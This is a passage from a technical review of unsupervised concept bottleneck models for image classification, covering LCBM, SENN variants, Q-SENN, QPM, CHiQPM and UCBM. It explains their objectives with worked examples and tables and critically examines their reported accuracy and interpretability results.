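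Xiang and colleagues used these concepts to find and remove 6,463 training images, then retrained the linear classifier. They chose which groups of phrases to filter on using labels marking the images from the source with patches, so this step was not label-free. Of the flagged images, 95.5% came from that source. Pasting a patch onto a malignant lesion that the classifier had recognised made it miss the cancer 74.9% of the time before filtering and 59.9% afterwards.

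That is an improvement, but the classifier still missed most of these cancers when a patch was present. Part of the improvement may also come from training on fewer benign images. The filter removed roughly 6,200 of them, which may make the classifier call fewer lesions benign, with or without a patch. Removing the same number of benign images at random would show how much of the 15 points comes from removing the patches.

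## LCBM: on-or-off concepts with a vector of detail behind each

In the systems described so far, each concept passes a single number to the classifier. That number can show that a bird has wings, but not also their colour and shape. One remedy is to add more concepts, and three of the five unsupervised systems tested in *CBM-Bench* use between 4,741 and 8,192 of them. De Santis and colleagues wanted a list short enough for a person to understand, so their Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) has few concepts and gives each one a vector of 128 numbers, which the model uses whenever the concept is present.

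A short list of concepts makes both classification and reconstruction harder. On Tiny ImageNet, training has to find 30 visual features that separate 200 classes, and the contrastive version of BotCL classified only about a third of the images correctly. The decoder in BotCL's reconstruction version has to redraw a whole photograph from 30 numbers, and it did this badly.

### SENN with a variational autoencoder

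DiSENN, an earlier attempt to improve SENN, kept one number per concept but replaced the autoencoder with a variational one. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the student paper that presents DiSENN, found few digit explanations from SENN that made sense. Gandini and Genoni also report in *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME* that SENN failed to give meaningful explanations on MNIST. For each concept, DiSENN's encoder outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single value. A penalty with weight $\beta$ keeps the resulting distributions close to a unit Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, in which all the concepts are independent.

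DiSENN explains a concept by changing its value step by step and showing what the decoder draws. This shows more of a concept's range than a few top images do. In one example, the first concept changed the width of a digit and the second changed its angle. But in the students' explanation of a 7, two of the concepts overlapped.

The unit Gaussian helps little in separating concepts, because rotated mixtures of width and slant fit it as well as width and slant themselves. Locatello and colleagues' theorem rests on this ambiguity.

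*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* describes a second attempt, VaeSENN, which has two variational autoencoders. One learns style, such as the rotation of a digit, and its decoder also receives the class label. The other learns the concepts, and its decoder also receives the style. Accuracy was similar to SENN's and the decoder was more robust to noisy concept values, but the concepts were not clearly more distinct. The design also encourages class codes, because once the decoder has a digit's style, the concepts mainly have to supply which digit it is.

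### A switch and a vector

LCBM's vectors come from models trained with concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors for each concept, $c^+$ for when it is present and $c^-$ for when it is absent. They mix the two according to the probability $p$ that the concept is present:

$$c = p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-$$

The result is a concept embedding, a vector that holds more detail than a single activation. In one test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a model on 28 of CUB's 112 concepts. A linear classifier could then predict the other 84 from the embeddings with 94.3% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the embeddings are interpretable. It also means that the vectors for the 28 concepts contain a lot of information that the concepts' names don't cover.

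LCBM learns without concept labels and uses one embedding per concept. A pretrained backbone, which stays frozen during training, turns the image into features. For each concept $j$, a small network turns those features into an embedding $c_j$. The model also learns a fixed vector $t_j$ of the same length, the concept's prototype. The probability that the concept is present depends on how well the two match:

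$$\pi_j = \sigma(c_j \cdot t_j)$$

For example, with two numbers per vector instead of 128, an embedding of $(2,\ 1)$ and a prototype of $(1,\ 1)$ have a dot product of 3, which gives a probability of 0.95.

LCBM then draws a concept score $\hat c_j$, which is 1 with probability $\pi_j$ and 0 otherwise. Gradients can't pass through a coin toss, so training uses a smooth approximation of it. For every class $i$, another network $\phi_i$ reads the embedding and outputs the relevance score, and the class score is

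$$s_i = \sum_j \phi_i(c_j)\,\hat c_j .$$

The decoder receives every embedding multiplied by its concept score, so absent concepts contribute only zeros.

The explanation lists the products $\phi_i(c_j)\,\hat c_j$. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, a photograph of a dark-eyed junco, a small songbird, activates one concept for eyes and beak, one for wings and one for tree trunks. The two bird concepts contribute 1.8 and 1.6 to the junco score, and the tree trunk concept contributes only 0.1.

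### Deriving the objective

De Santis and colleagues derive the training loss by assuming that a hidden pattern of concepts $c$ produces both the image $x$ and the class label $y$. Given the concepts, the image and the label are independent. The probability of seeing them together is then a sum over all patterns:

$$p(x,y) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the prior, which states how common each concept should be before anyone looks at an image. Training should make $p(x,y)$ large for the real images and labels, but with 30 on-or-off concepts the sum has about a billion terms. LCBM therefore uses its encoder, $q(c\mid x)$, to pick out the patterns that are likely for a given image. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the sum into an average over those patterns:

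$$\log p(x,y) = \log \sum_c q(c\mid x)\,\frac{p(c)\,p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)}{q(c\mid x)}$$

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 4, for instance, the logarithm of the average is 0.92 and the average logarithm is 0.69. Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound, which splits into three parts:

$$\log p(x,y) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x\mid c)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y\mid c)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c\mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

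The first part rewards good reconstructions. Because LCBM models the image as a Gaussian around the decoder's output, this amounts to a squared pixel error. The second part is the usual reward for predicting the right class. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the encoder's probabilities equal the prior and positive otherwise. For one concept with probability $\pi$ and prior $\alpha$, it is

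$$\pi\log\frac{\pi}{\alpha} + (1-\pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{1-\alpha}.$$

De Santis and colleagues call these parts representativity, completeness and alignment. The name "alignment" overstates what the last part does, because the prior only sets how often a concept should be active and contains no information about what people recognise.

The penalty applies only to the on-or-off scores. The classifier and the decoder also receive the embeddings, and nothing in the objective limits how much information they contain.

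### Why the prior applies to the batch

De Santis and colleagues use a prior of 0.2, so each concept should be active in about a fifth of the images. LCBM averages a concept's probability over a batch of images, and the penalty compares that average with 0.2. If the penalty were applied to each image separately, it would be lowest when the model gave each concept a probability of 0.2 every time, and no concept would ever be clearly present or absent.

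The table shows both versions of the penalty for one concept and a batch of five images.

| Probabilities in the five images | Penalty per image, averaged | Penalty on the batch average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

A concept that is certainly present in one image and certainly absent from the other four costs 0.50 under the first version and nothing under the second. The difference is exactly the information that the concept gives about which of the five images it came from, so averaging over the batch stops penalising concepts for telling images apart. (The objective is then no longer strictly a lower bound on $\log p(x,y)$.)

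The batch penalty doesn't favour confident answers either, since it is also zero for the first row. Confidence has to come from the other two parts of the objective, because a concept that switches on at random in a fifth of the images would disrupt both classification and reconstruction.

The penalty discourages concepts that are never active, a problem BotCL had on MNIST. It also discourages the odd-or-even shortcut. A unit active for every odd digit would be on half the time and incur a penalty of 0.22, while a unit for a single digit would be on a tenth of the time and incur a penalty of 0.04.

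But the penalty treats each concept separately, so it is no higher for two identical concepts than for two different ones. The concepts can also satisfy the penalty by acting as a code for the class. For example, each class could have its own set of six active concepts out of 30. There are 593,775 such sets, and each concept could still be active in a fifth of the images.

### Accuracy with few concepts

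De Santis and colleagues tested LCBM on the same seven tasks as BotCL and SENN. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-18 backbone. LF-CBM is a label-free bottleneck model that learns its concepts from CLIP's scores.

| Task | Classes | Concepts | LCBM | Best other concept model | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 2 | 10 | 97.3 | 98.0 (BotCL, contrast) | 98.6 |
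| MNIST, sum of two digits | 19 | 10 | 75.4 | 70.5 (ProtoPNet) | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 15 | 81.3 | 78.7 (LF-CBM) | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 | 57.9 | 50.8 (ProtoPNet) | 59.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 30 | 57.8 | 43.1 (LF-CBM) | 57.6 |
| Skin lesions | 4 | 14 | 81.8 | 81.8 (ProtoPNet) | 82.2 |
| CUB | 200 | 112 | 60.5 | 58.8 (LF-CBM) | 68.0 |

LCBM's advantage over other concept models is largest when there are few concepts for many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, LCBM beat the next-best concept model by almost 15 points and matched the unrestricted network. De Santis and colleagues write that LCBM never falls more than one or two points behind that network, but on CUB the gap was 7.4 points. With a vision transformer backbone, the gap on CUB shrank to 0.6 points, and LCBM reached 71.9% on Tiny ImageNet, against 73.0% for the unrestricted network.

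These results come from LCBM's own developers, and *CBM-Bench* did not include the model. The comparison with BotCL and SENN is also uneven, because each of LCBM's 30 concepts has an embedding of 128 numbers, for a total of 3,840. If six concepts are active in an image, the classifier can use 768 numbers, more than the 512 features per location that ResNet-18 produces. In terms of size, this is no longer a bottleneck, so it isn't surprising that LCBM classifies almost as well as a network without one.

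An experiment with different embedding sizes also indicates that some of the accuracy depends on detail beyond whether a concept is present. On both datasets tested, accuracy rose as the embeddings grew and then levelled off, so De Santis and colleagues settled on embeddings of 128 numbers.

The same applies to the reconstructions. LCBM's squared pixel error on Tiny ImageNet was 0.72, against 1.10 for SENN and 1.35 for BotCL. On skin lesions it was 0.32, about half of SENN's 0.61, while on CUB both scored 0.05. During training, LCBM's concepts also kept gaining information about the image, while most of the other models' concepts lost it. De Santis and colleagues attribute both results to the embeddings, so the results are little evidence of what the on-or-off scores represent. They also list the decoder as a limitation because, even with the extra detail, it has trouble drawing what the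 concepts encode.

### Agreement with human concepts

Five of the tasks have human concept labels that the models did not use in training. De Santis and colleagues paired each learned concept with a human one, choosing the pairs that fit best, and scored the fit with F1.

| Task | LCBM | LF-CBM | SENN | BotCL, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| MNIST, sum of two digits | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
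| CIFAR-100 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Skin lesions | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| CUB | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

De Santis and colleagues name LF-CBM as the runner-up throughout, but SENN came second on both MNIST tasks. For comparison with the lower scores, a unit that is active for every image would have an F1 of 0.33 for a feature present in a fifth of the images.

The most striking result is on the odd-or-even task, where LCBM's ten concepts lined up with the ten digits even though the class labels distinguish only two groups. This may be because the decoder has to redraw the digit, the prior discourages a single unit for all odd digits, and the model had exactly as many concepts as there are digits. In the task with two digits, a given digit appears in 19% of random pairs, which is almost exactly the prior. Reconstruction alone can't explain the odd-or-even result, since SENN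 and BotCL's reconstruction version also have decoders and scored 0.61 and 0.47. De Santis and colleagues varied the embedding size but did not report training LCBM without its decoder or its prior, so it is unclear which of these factors mattered most.

Outside CUB, the human concepts in this test are mostly categories, such as digits or types of skin lesion, rather than visible parts. A good score on those datasets shows that LCBM can find sensible subgroups. CUB is the better test of whether it finds parts and colours. LCBM scores 0.55 there, clearly higher than the other models, but its concepts still match the human ones only loosely.

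De Santis and colleagues also used the concept alignment score from *Concept Embedding Models*. It groups images by their vectors for one concept and measures how consistently the images in each group share the same human label for that concept. LCBM scored 0.63 on CUB, and no other model exceeded 0.15. However, embeddings that encode the class can also score well. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that their embeddings for "has white wings" placed birds of the same species next to each other. If every bird of a species has the same label for white wings, grouping the images by species gives a perfect score, whether or not the vector describes wings.

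The images that activate each concept most suggest that some concepts are more useful for explanation than others. On Tiny ImageNet, one concept covers flowers and plants, another long, thin objects, and another large mammals such as bison and bears. For a hooded merganser, a kind of duck, LCBM used an orange wing, a crest and a black beak, which are features a birder would want in an explanation. On CIFAR-10, however, two of the 15 concepts are the classes "horse" and "truck", and two others respond to dark and light backgrounds.

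### The study with 72 people

De Santis and colleagues compared LCBM's concepts with BotCL's in a study with 72 people. Each participant answered 18 questions, half of them about each model. There were three kinds of question:

- Find the one image out of five that doesn't belong to the concept.
- Look at four images of a concept and choose another that belongs with them.
- Name the concept in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

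With LCBM's concepts, participants' accuracy was up to 25% higher at finding the intruder and up to 64% higher at completing the set. The names they gave were also more similar to one another, by up to 0.35 when compared using a language model that turns phrases into vectors.

This is good evidence that the top images for LCBM's concepts look more alike to people. However, the figures are maximums, and each person answered only nine questions per model, so they judged only a few concepts. The tasks also favour concepts that coincide with a category. One sample question shows four photographs of coral, which almost anyone could name and match. A unit that detected the class "coral" would do as well there as one that detected a texture. Participants saw neither the embeddings nor the relevance scores, so the study tested whether people could recognise the concepts, not whether they could follow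 a prediction.

### Switching concepts on and off

De Santis and colleagues flipped concept scores at random to see how much accuracy fell. To switch a concept off, they set its score to 0. To switch it on, they set the score to 1 and replaced its embedding with the prototype. They couldn't correct mistakes, as Koh and colleagues did with the x-rays, because nobody knows the true values of discovered concepts.

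Flipping more scores sharply reduced accuracy on five of the seven tasks. LCBM's losses were among the largest on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Embedding models trained with concept labels usually respond less to such changes, unless training includes random corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that these corrections train the classifier to use the corrected concepts. LCBM responds without them, probably because an absent concept passes on only zeros. In a concept embedding model, an absent concept still contributes a vector, which may contain information about the class.

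Flipping every score hardly affected the skin-lesion model, and accuracy on odd or even digits fell only to 50%, the level of guessing. A model that recognised all ten digits and gave them equal weight should do much worse, getting every digit wrong. For a picture of a 4, the flip switches off the 4 and switches on five odd digits and four even ones, so the model should predict "odd". The drop may have been smaller because the prototypes don't lead to the same relevance scores as the embeddings of real images do.

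These tests confirm that the class scores depend on the concept scores, which the formula already guarantees, even for meaningless units.

### Same concepts, different class

De Santis and colleagues describe LCBM as interpretable because each prediction is a weighted sum of concept scores. That is true for any single image, but the weights change from image to image, as they do in SENN. In LCBM, they come from the embedding.

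Suppose that, for the earlier concept with prototype $(1,\ 1)$, the relevance score for class A is the first number in the embedding and the score for class B is the second. One image has the embedding $(2,\ 1)$ and another has $(1,\ 2)$, and the concept is present in both with a probability of 0.95. The first image gets 2 points for A and 1 for B, and the second gets 1 for A and 2 for B. The model chooses different classes for the two images, even though the concept is equally active in both, because their embeddings differ. The numbers in those embeddings have no names. With fixed weights, as in BotCL, two images with identical activations always get the same class.

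This problem arises in one of De Santis and colleagues' examples, where LCBM correctly labels a photograph of an Asian woman in a kimono using one concept for human faces and another for clothing. They explain that the model recognised an Asian woman and her clothes. But the list of concepts only contains "face", which would be active for anyone. If the woman's apparent ethnicity affected the prediction, that information was in the face embedding, where a user checking for bias would not see it.

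Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, call a model locally interpretable if people can see how concepts affect a single prediction, and globally interpretable if they can understand its behaviour on any possible input. Two of LCBM's developers co-wrote that paper. By these definitions, LCBM is interpretable locally but not globally, because there is no fixed set of weights to inspect in advance.

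Debot and colleagues' own model selects a logical rule for each image from a short learned list and applies it to the concepts. They prove that this selection alone can determine the answer, so that the concepts make no difference. Suppose the list contains three rules for answering "yes": always, only if every concept is present, and only if every concept is absent. A network that selects freely among them can produce any answer for any image. To output "yes", it selects the first rule. To output "no", it selects the second if some concept is absent and the third if they are all present. To prevent this, Debot and colleagues train the rules to resemble the concept patterns they apply to, and anyone can read the whole list before using the model.

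LCBM has a similar loophole. It could sort images into five equal groups by an arbitrary rule and give each group one concept. Every concept would then be active in a fifth of the images, so the prior would impose no penalty. The embedding of the one active concept could carry the information needed to classify the image and roughly redraw it. Meaningless concepts could therefore largely satisfy all three parts of the objective, although the digit results show that training can do far better.

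A simple experiment could measure how much LCBM relies on the hidden detail. The prototypes are the same for every image, so $\phi_i(t_j)$ gives one weight for each pair of class and concept. Researchers could classify the test images using only these weights and the on-or-off scores, or train a new linear classifier on the scores, as Saralajew and colleagues did for concept embedding models. De Santis and colleagues report no such test for LCBM, so it isn't clear how much of its 57.8% on Tiny ImageNet would remain if the classifier had only the 30 concepts a user can see.

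## Q-SENN: a few features per class, counted for or against

In SENN and LCBM, the weight of a concept can change from one image to the next. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, fixed the weights and rounded them, so that each concept counts for a class, counts against it or has no effect on it. They kept SENN's three requirements (fidelity, diversity and grounding) but dropped its image decoder. The concepts, which they call features, start as units of an ordinary trained network, and further training adapts them to a small set of links between features and classes.

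### The training loop

Q-SENN extends the SLDD-Model, a classifier with few features and few links, which the same group presented in *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023). For bird photographs, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train an ordinary classifier. A pretrained 50-layer network, ResNet-50, learns the 200 species in 150 passes through the training images. It produces 2,048 feature maps, and averaging a map over its cells gives the feature's activation.
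2. Select 50 features. An algorithm called glm-saga fits a linear classifier with a penalty on its weights, then relaxes the penalty until a new feature enters. That feature joins the selection, and the search restarts until there are 50.
3. Fit a sparse linear classifier to the selected features. The penalty drives many weights to exactly zero.
4. Round the weights. Keep the 1,000 largest in absolute size, an average of five per species, and set the rest to zero. Replace each remaining weight with $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is their average size.
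5. Fine-tune the network for ten passes with these links fixed, so that the features adapt to the classes they serve.

Steps 3 to 5 run four times, and the last round of fine-tuning takes 40 passes. Norrenbrock and colleagues repeat the steps because fine-tuning makes the features more general. A link that relied on a coincidence, such as a typical background, may then stop helping, and the next fit can drop it.

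### Making features attend to different places

The feature diversity loss takes over part of the job of keeping concepts distinct. Let $m^l_{ij}$ be the value of feature $l$'s map in cell $(i,j)$, $f_l$ its activation, and $w_{\hat c l}$ its weight for the predicted class $\hat c$. The loss is

$$\hat s^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(m^l_{ij})}{\sum_{i'j'}\exp(m^l_{i'j'})}\cdot\frac{f_l}{\max f}\cdot\frac{|w_{\hat c l}|}{\lVert w_{\hat c}\rVert_2}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}} = -\sum_{ij}\max_l \hat s^{\,l}_{ij}.$$

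The first factor turns each map into shares that add up to 1. The other two give more influence to features that are strongly active and matter for the predicted class. Only the largest value in each cell counts, so a second feature that is active in the same cell adds nothing.

For example, if two equally active features have equal weights, the last factor is 0.71 for both. The loss is then −1.41 if each feature concentrates on a different single cell, and −0.71 if both concentrate on the same one. Spreading both maps evenly over the image also gives −0.71, so the loss favours features that are concentrated as well as separate. Training adds this loss to the classification loss with a weight of 0.196 for ResNet-50.

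The loss compares only the locations that features highlight, so it discourages a model from using both the colour and the shape of a beak for one species, even though they are different concepts. Conversely, features that highlight different places may still respond to the whole bird, as in BotCL.

### A decision with three features

Suppose a model has three features and two classes, and step 3 has produced these weights:

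| Class | Yellow head | Red shoulder | Black body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow-headed blackbird | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Red-winged blackbird | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Keeping the five largest removes the −0.1. The other five have an average size of 0.6, so the rounded table is:

| Class | Yellow head | Red shoulder | Black body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow-headed blackbird | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Red-winged blackbird | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

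In one photograph, the activations are 1.0 for the yellow head, 0.1 for the red shoulder and 0.8 for the black body. The yellow-headed blackbird scores $0.6 \times (1.0+0.8) = 1.08$, and the red-winged blackbird scores $0.6 \times (-1.0+0.1+0.8) = -0.06$. In a second photograph, the head is in shade and the activations are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9. The scores become 0.78 and 0.36.

The margin shrinks, but the rule stays the same. A yellow head and a black body count equally for the yellow-headed blackbird in every image, and a person can read that rule before the model classifies any photograph. In SENN, the rule could have differed between the two photographs.

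Fixed weights are enough to make the rule constant, as in BotCL, but rounding also changes the features the model learns. Before rounding, raising the black-body activation by 1 favoured the yellow-headed blackbird by 0.4, so training could better separate the two species by making that feature respond more strongly to this one. After rounding, the same increase raises both species' scores by 0.6, which doesn't help to separate them.

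The real model also adds a constant for each class and subtracts each feature's training average from its activation, so a missing feature has a negative activation. A missing yellow head would therefore raise the red-winged blackbird's score.

### Fidelity, diversity and grounding as numbers

Norrenbrock and colleagues measure fidelity as classification accuracy, which a class code would satisfy as well as real parts would. For diversity, they take the five features with the largest weights for the predicted class and convert their maps into shares $S^1,\dots,S^5$:

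$$\text{diversity@5} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{ij}\max\big(S^1_{ij},\dots,S^5_{ij}\big)$$

This is 20% when all five maps coincide and 100% when they don't overlap.

They use two measures for grounding. Dependence is the share of a decision that comes from its most important feature, averaged over $N$ images:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{\max_l |w_{\hat c l}f_l|}{\sum_l |w_{\hat c l}f_l|}$$

In the first blackbird photograph it is $0.60/1.08 = 56\%$. A high value suggests that single features recognise whole classes. The other measure, alignment, is based on the attribute, out of CUB's 312, whose presence most raises a feature's average activation. Alignment for that feature is the size of this rise divided by the feature's overall average activation minus its minimum.

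The table shows results with ResNet-50. "Sparse layer only" is glm-saga applied to an ordinary network without fine-tuning. ImageNet here means all 1,000 classes.

| Model | Accuracy, CUB | Accuracy, ImageNet | Diversity, CUB | Diversity, ImageNet | Dependence, CUB | Dependence, ImageNet | Alignment, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 86.7 | 76.1 | 51.6 | 52.0 | 10.4 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
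| Sparse layer only | 77.7 | 58.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 49.2 | 53.6 | 1.0 |
| Supervised bottleneck | 82.2 | – | 71.0 | – | 6.1 | – | 3.0 |
| SLDD-Model | 85.7 | 72.7 | 67.2 | 58.8 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 1.9 |
| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 74.3 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 30.0 | 30.7 | 2.2 |

With 50 features instead of 2,048, Q-SENN comes within one percentage point of the unrestricted network's accuracy on CUB and within two points on ImageNet. BotCL's 74.0% on CUB isn't directly comparable, because BotCL used a smaller backbone and smaller images. Q-SENN's lead over the SLDD-Model on CUB is within the variation between training runs.

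The two grounding measures are harder to interpret. Rounding makes all non-zero weights equal, which by itself tends to lower dependence towards 20%, the minimum possible with five features. The unrestricted network scores even lower only because it spreads each decision over thousands of small contributions.

Alignment can't distinguish a feature that detects a part from one that detects a species. Suppose 5% of photographs show a certain attribute. A feature that detects it perfectly scores $1/0.05 = 20$. Now suppose one species makes up 0.5% of the photographs and always shows the attribute. A feature that detects only that species has an average activation of 0.1 when the attribute is present and 0.005 overall, so it also scores 20. This may be why Q-SENN without rounding had higher alignment (3.1) despite much higher dependence (46.8%).

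The most convincing test uses TravelingBirds, a version of CUB with replaced backgrounds. Each species appears against its own type of scene in training and against random scenes in testing. The unrestricted network's accuracy fell to 39.4%, while Q-SENN reached 67.3% and the SLDD-Model 64.1%. Without repeated fitting, Q-SENN scored 63.9%, which supports the idea that the repetition removes links based on background. Without rounding, it scored 70.0%, so rounding reduced robustness somewhat here.

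### Naming the features with CLIP

To name a feature without attribute labels, Norrenbrock and colleagues turn each of CUB's attributes into a phrase such as "This is a photo of a red wing of a bird". CLIP gives every training image $i$ a similarity $s_{ip}$ to each phrase $p$. The score of the phrase for feature $j$ is

$$A_{jp} = \sum_i v_{ij}\,s_{ip},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the feature's activation, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is high when CLIP finds the phrase more fitting for images that activate the feature than for the rest. The highest-scoring phrase becomes the name.

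They then used CUB's labels to rank the attributes by how much each one raised the feature's activation. The attribute CLIP chose had an average rank of 43 out of 312, compared with about 156 for a random choice and 123 for the best fixed ordering. Among attributes of the same type, such as wing colour, its average rank was 2.7, compared with 7.3 for a random choice. CLIP is useful for suggesting a colour once the body part is known, but its first choice overall is often wrong. Names with higher scores tended to be better, so a low score gives users some warning that a name may be wrong.

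The method returns a name for every feature, even one that responds to an arbitrary group of species. Checking which classes use a feature can help judge whether its name fits. In one SLDD-Model, Norrenbrock and colleagues found a feature that matched needle-shaped bills. The model linked it to all four species in which more than 30% of the photographs show such a bill.

### How far a feature belongs to one class

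Q-SENN's classes are awkward to compare because some have many links and others few. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives every class exactly five features, all counting in its favour, and no constant. It uses an optimiser to choose the 50 features and all the links together, instead of rounding fitted weights. The optimiser maximises the correlation between features and their classes, penalises choosing similar features, and forbids two classes from having the same five.

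They also introduce a direct measure of how closely a feature is tied to one class. For each feature, they calculate the largest share of its total activation that goes to any single class, with activations measured from the feature's minimum. Class-independence is 1 minus that share, averaged over the features. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) report class-independence for a further version. In the table, PIP-Net is a prototype model with 731 features on CUB, and all models use smaller images than in the Q-SENN experiments above.

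| Model | Accuracy, CUB | Accuracy, ImageNet | Class-independence, CUB | Class-independence, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 86.6 | 76.1 | 98.0 | 99.4 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0 | – | 75.6 | – |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5 | 72.7 | 96.2 | 98.6 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7 | 74.3 | 95.5 | 98.7 |
| QPM | 85.1 | 74.2 | 97.0 | 99.1 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3 | 75.3 | 94.1 | – |

On average, a PIP-Net feature has about a quarter of its activation on one species, and some of its features have 99%. For Q-SENN the average is 4.5%, so its features are clearly not detectors of single species. With 1,000 links and 50 features, each Q-SENN feature is linked to 20 species on average. A feature equally active for 20 species and inactive for the rest would have 5% of its activation on each, which gives a score of 95%. *CHiQPM* gives 90% for this ideal case, but the formula gives $1 - 1/20$.

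The features could still form a class code. A feature that fires for 20 randomly chosen species also scores 95%, and choosing five of 50 features gives more than two million combinations, more than enough to assign a different one to each of 200 species.

*QPM* also reports structural grounding, which measures how similar the links are within the 25 pairs of species with the most similar attributes. Random sets of five features would score about 10%. Q-SENN scores 23.4%, QPM 47.9% and CHiQPM 75.0%. QPM's links are therefore far from arbitrary, although species that look alike overall would also end up sharing features. CHiQPM's score is partly due to its design, which makes many pairs of similar classes share four of their five features.

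QPM separates two such species, the bronzed and the shiny cowbird, by a single feature that highlights the bronzed cowbird's red eye. When the eye isn't visible, the model may confuse them, as expected from the explanation. But Norrenbrock and colleagues found that this feature tracked red eyes only among species with similar links, and that it also responded to other things across all 200 species. The name "red eye" may therefore be wrong for a distant species that uses the same feature, even if it is right for cowbirds.

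When two classes share four of their five features, the classification loss trains almost only the fifth, which can then respond to anything typical of the species and become a detector for the whole species. To prevent this, CHiQPM adds a loss that rewards activity in all five features of the correct class and penalises activity in the others. It also sets negative activations to zero, so a missing feature no longer affects the scores. The added loss raised alignment from 3.0 to 3.8 without changing accuracy, though alignment would also rise if features became more specific to a species.

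The shared features also let CHiQPM give a less specific answer when the evidence is incomplete. If it returns every species that shares the predicted species' three most active features, in the same order of strength, the list has 2.1 species on average and includes the right one 91.6% of the time. For a bronzed cowbird with a pale, barely visible eye, the model returned a group of black birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues left human studies to future work, as they had with Q-SENN, so it is still untested whether such lists and explanations help people.

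## UCBM and M-CBM: concepts taken from a trained classifier

UCBM and M-CBM aim to explain a trained classifier's decisions with concepts it has already learned. Both record the features that the classifier computes for its training images, look for recurring directions in those features, and train only new layers on top. They leave the classifier itself unchanged, whereas Q-SENN starts from the units of a trained network and then fine-tunes the network to suit a small set of links.

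### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

SENN and the reconstruction version of BotCL have to reconstruct an image from its concepts, including where everything is. UCBM and M-CBM only have to reconstruct the backbone's final features, which for ResNet-18 are 512 numbers. Each is an average over the whole feature map, so most of the layout is already lost. The concepts have to capture a patch of reeds only to the extent that these features encode it.

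Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, treat this as a dictionary problem. Let each row of $A$ hold the features of one training image. The task is to find a matrix $C$, whose rows are the concept directions, and a matrix $U$, whose rows say how much of each direction an image needs:

$$\min_{U,\,C}\ \lVert A - UC\rVert^2, \qquad \text{with most entries of } U \text{ equal to zero.}$$

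Many methods for finding concepts in a trained network, including *k*-means, PCA and sparse autoencoders, solve this problem with different restrictions on $U$ and $C$.

Suppose the features are just two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: yellow head $(1,\ 0)$, black wing $(0,\ 1)$ and striped back $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. An image with features $(2.2,\ 1.6)$ has an exact decomposition into one part yellow head and two parts striped back:

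$$1\times(1,\ 0) + 2\times(0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.2,\ 1.6).$$

It also equals 2.2 parts yellow head and 1.6 parts black wing. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients favours the first version, whose coefficients add up to 3.0 rather than 3.8. As in this example, a dictionary can hold more concepts than there are features, provided that few are active at once.

The reconstruction error has the same ambiguity as SENN's loss, because an invertible matrix can mix the directions without changing the error. Only the restrictions on $U$ and $C$ can favour one set of directions over another.

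### How UCBM picks a few concepts per image

UCBM finds its directions with CRAFT, which requires every entry of $U$ and $C$ to be zero or positive, so an image's features are a sum of concepts and no concept can cancel another. To interpret a concept, people look at the image crops that match it best.

To classify an image, UCBM takes the cosine similarity between the image's features $a$ and each direction $c_j$ instead of solving for the coefficients again. For the image above, the similarities are 0.81 for yellow head, 0.59 for black wing and 0.96 for striped back. Black wing scores 0.59 even though the decomposition didn't use it. In real models, too, similarities are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every concept influences every prediction a little.

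UCBM therefore puts a gate before the linear classifier. The gate subtracts a learned offset $o_j$ from each similarity, keeps the $k$ largest results and sets the rest to zero:

$$\pi(s) = \mathrm{TopK}_k(s - o)$$

With $k=2$ and no offsets, the gate in the example removes the concept "black wing". The classifier is linear, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights near zero. Schrodi and colleagues also drop concepts at random during training, because early versions relied too much on a single concept.

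The table shows how many concepts were active per image and how many were needed to account for 95% of the predicted class's score. Places-365 is a dataset of scene photographs.

| Dataset | Concepts available | Active per image | Needed for 95%, with gate | Needed for 95%, without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 42 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| CUB | 200 | 64 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
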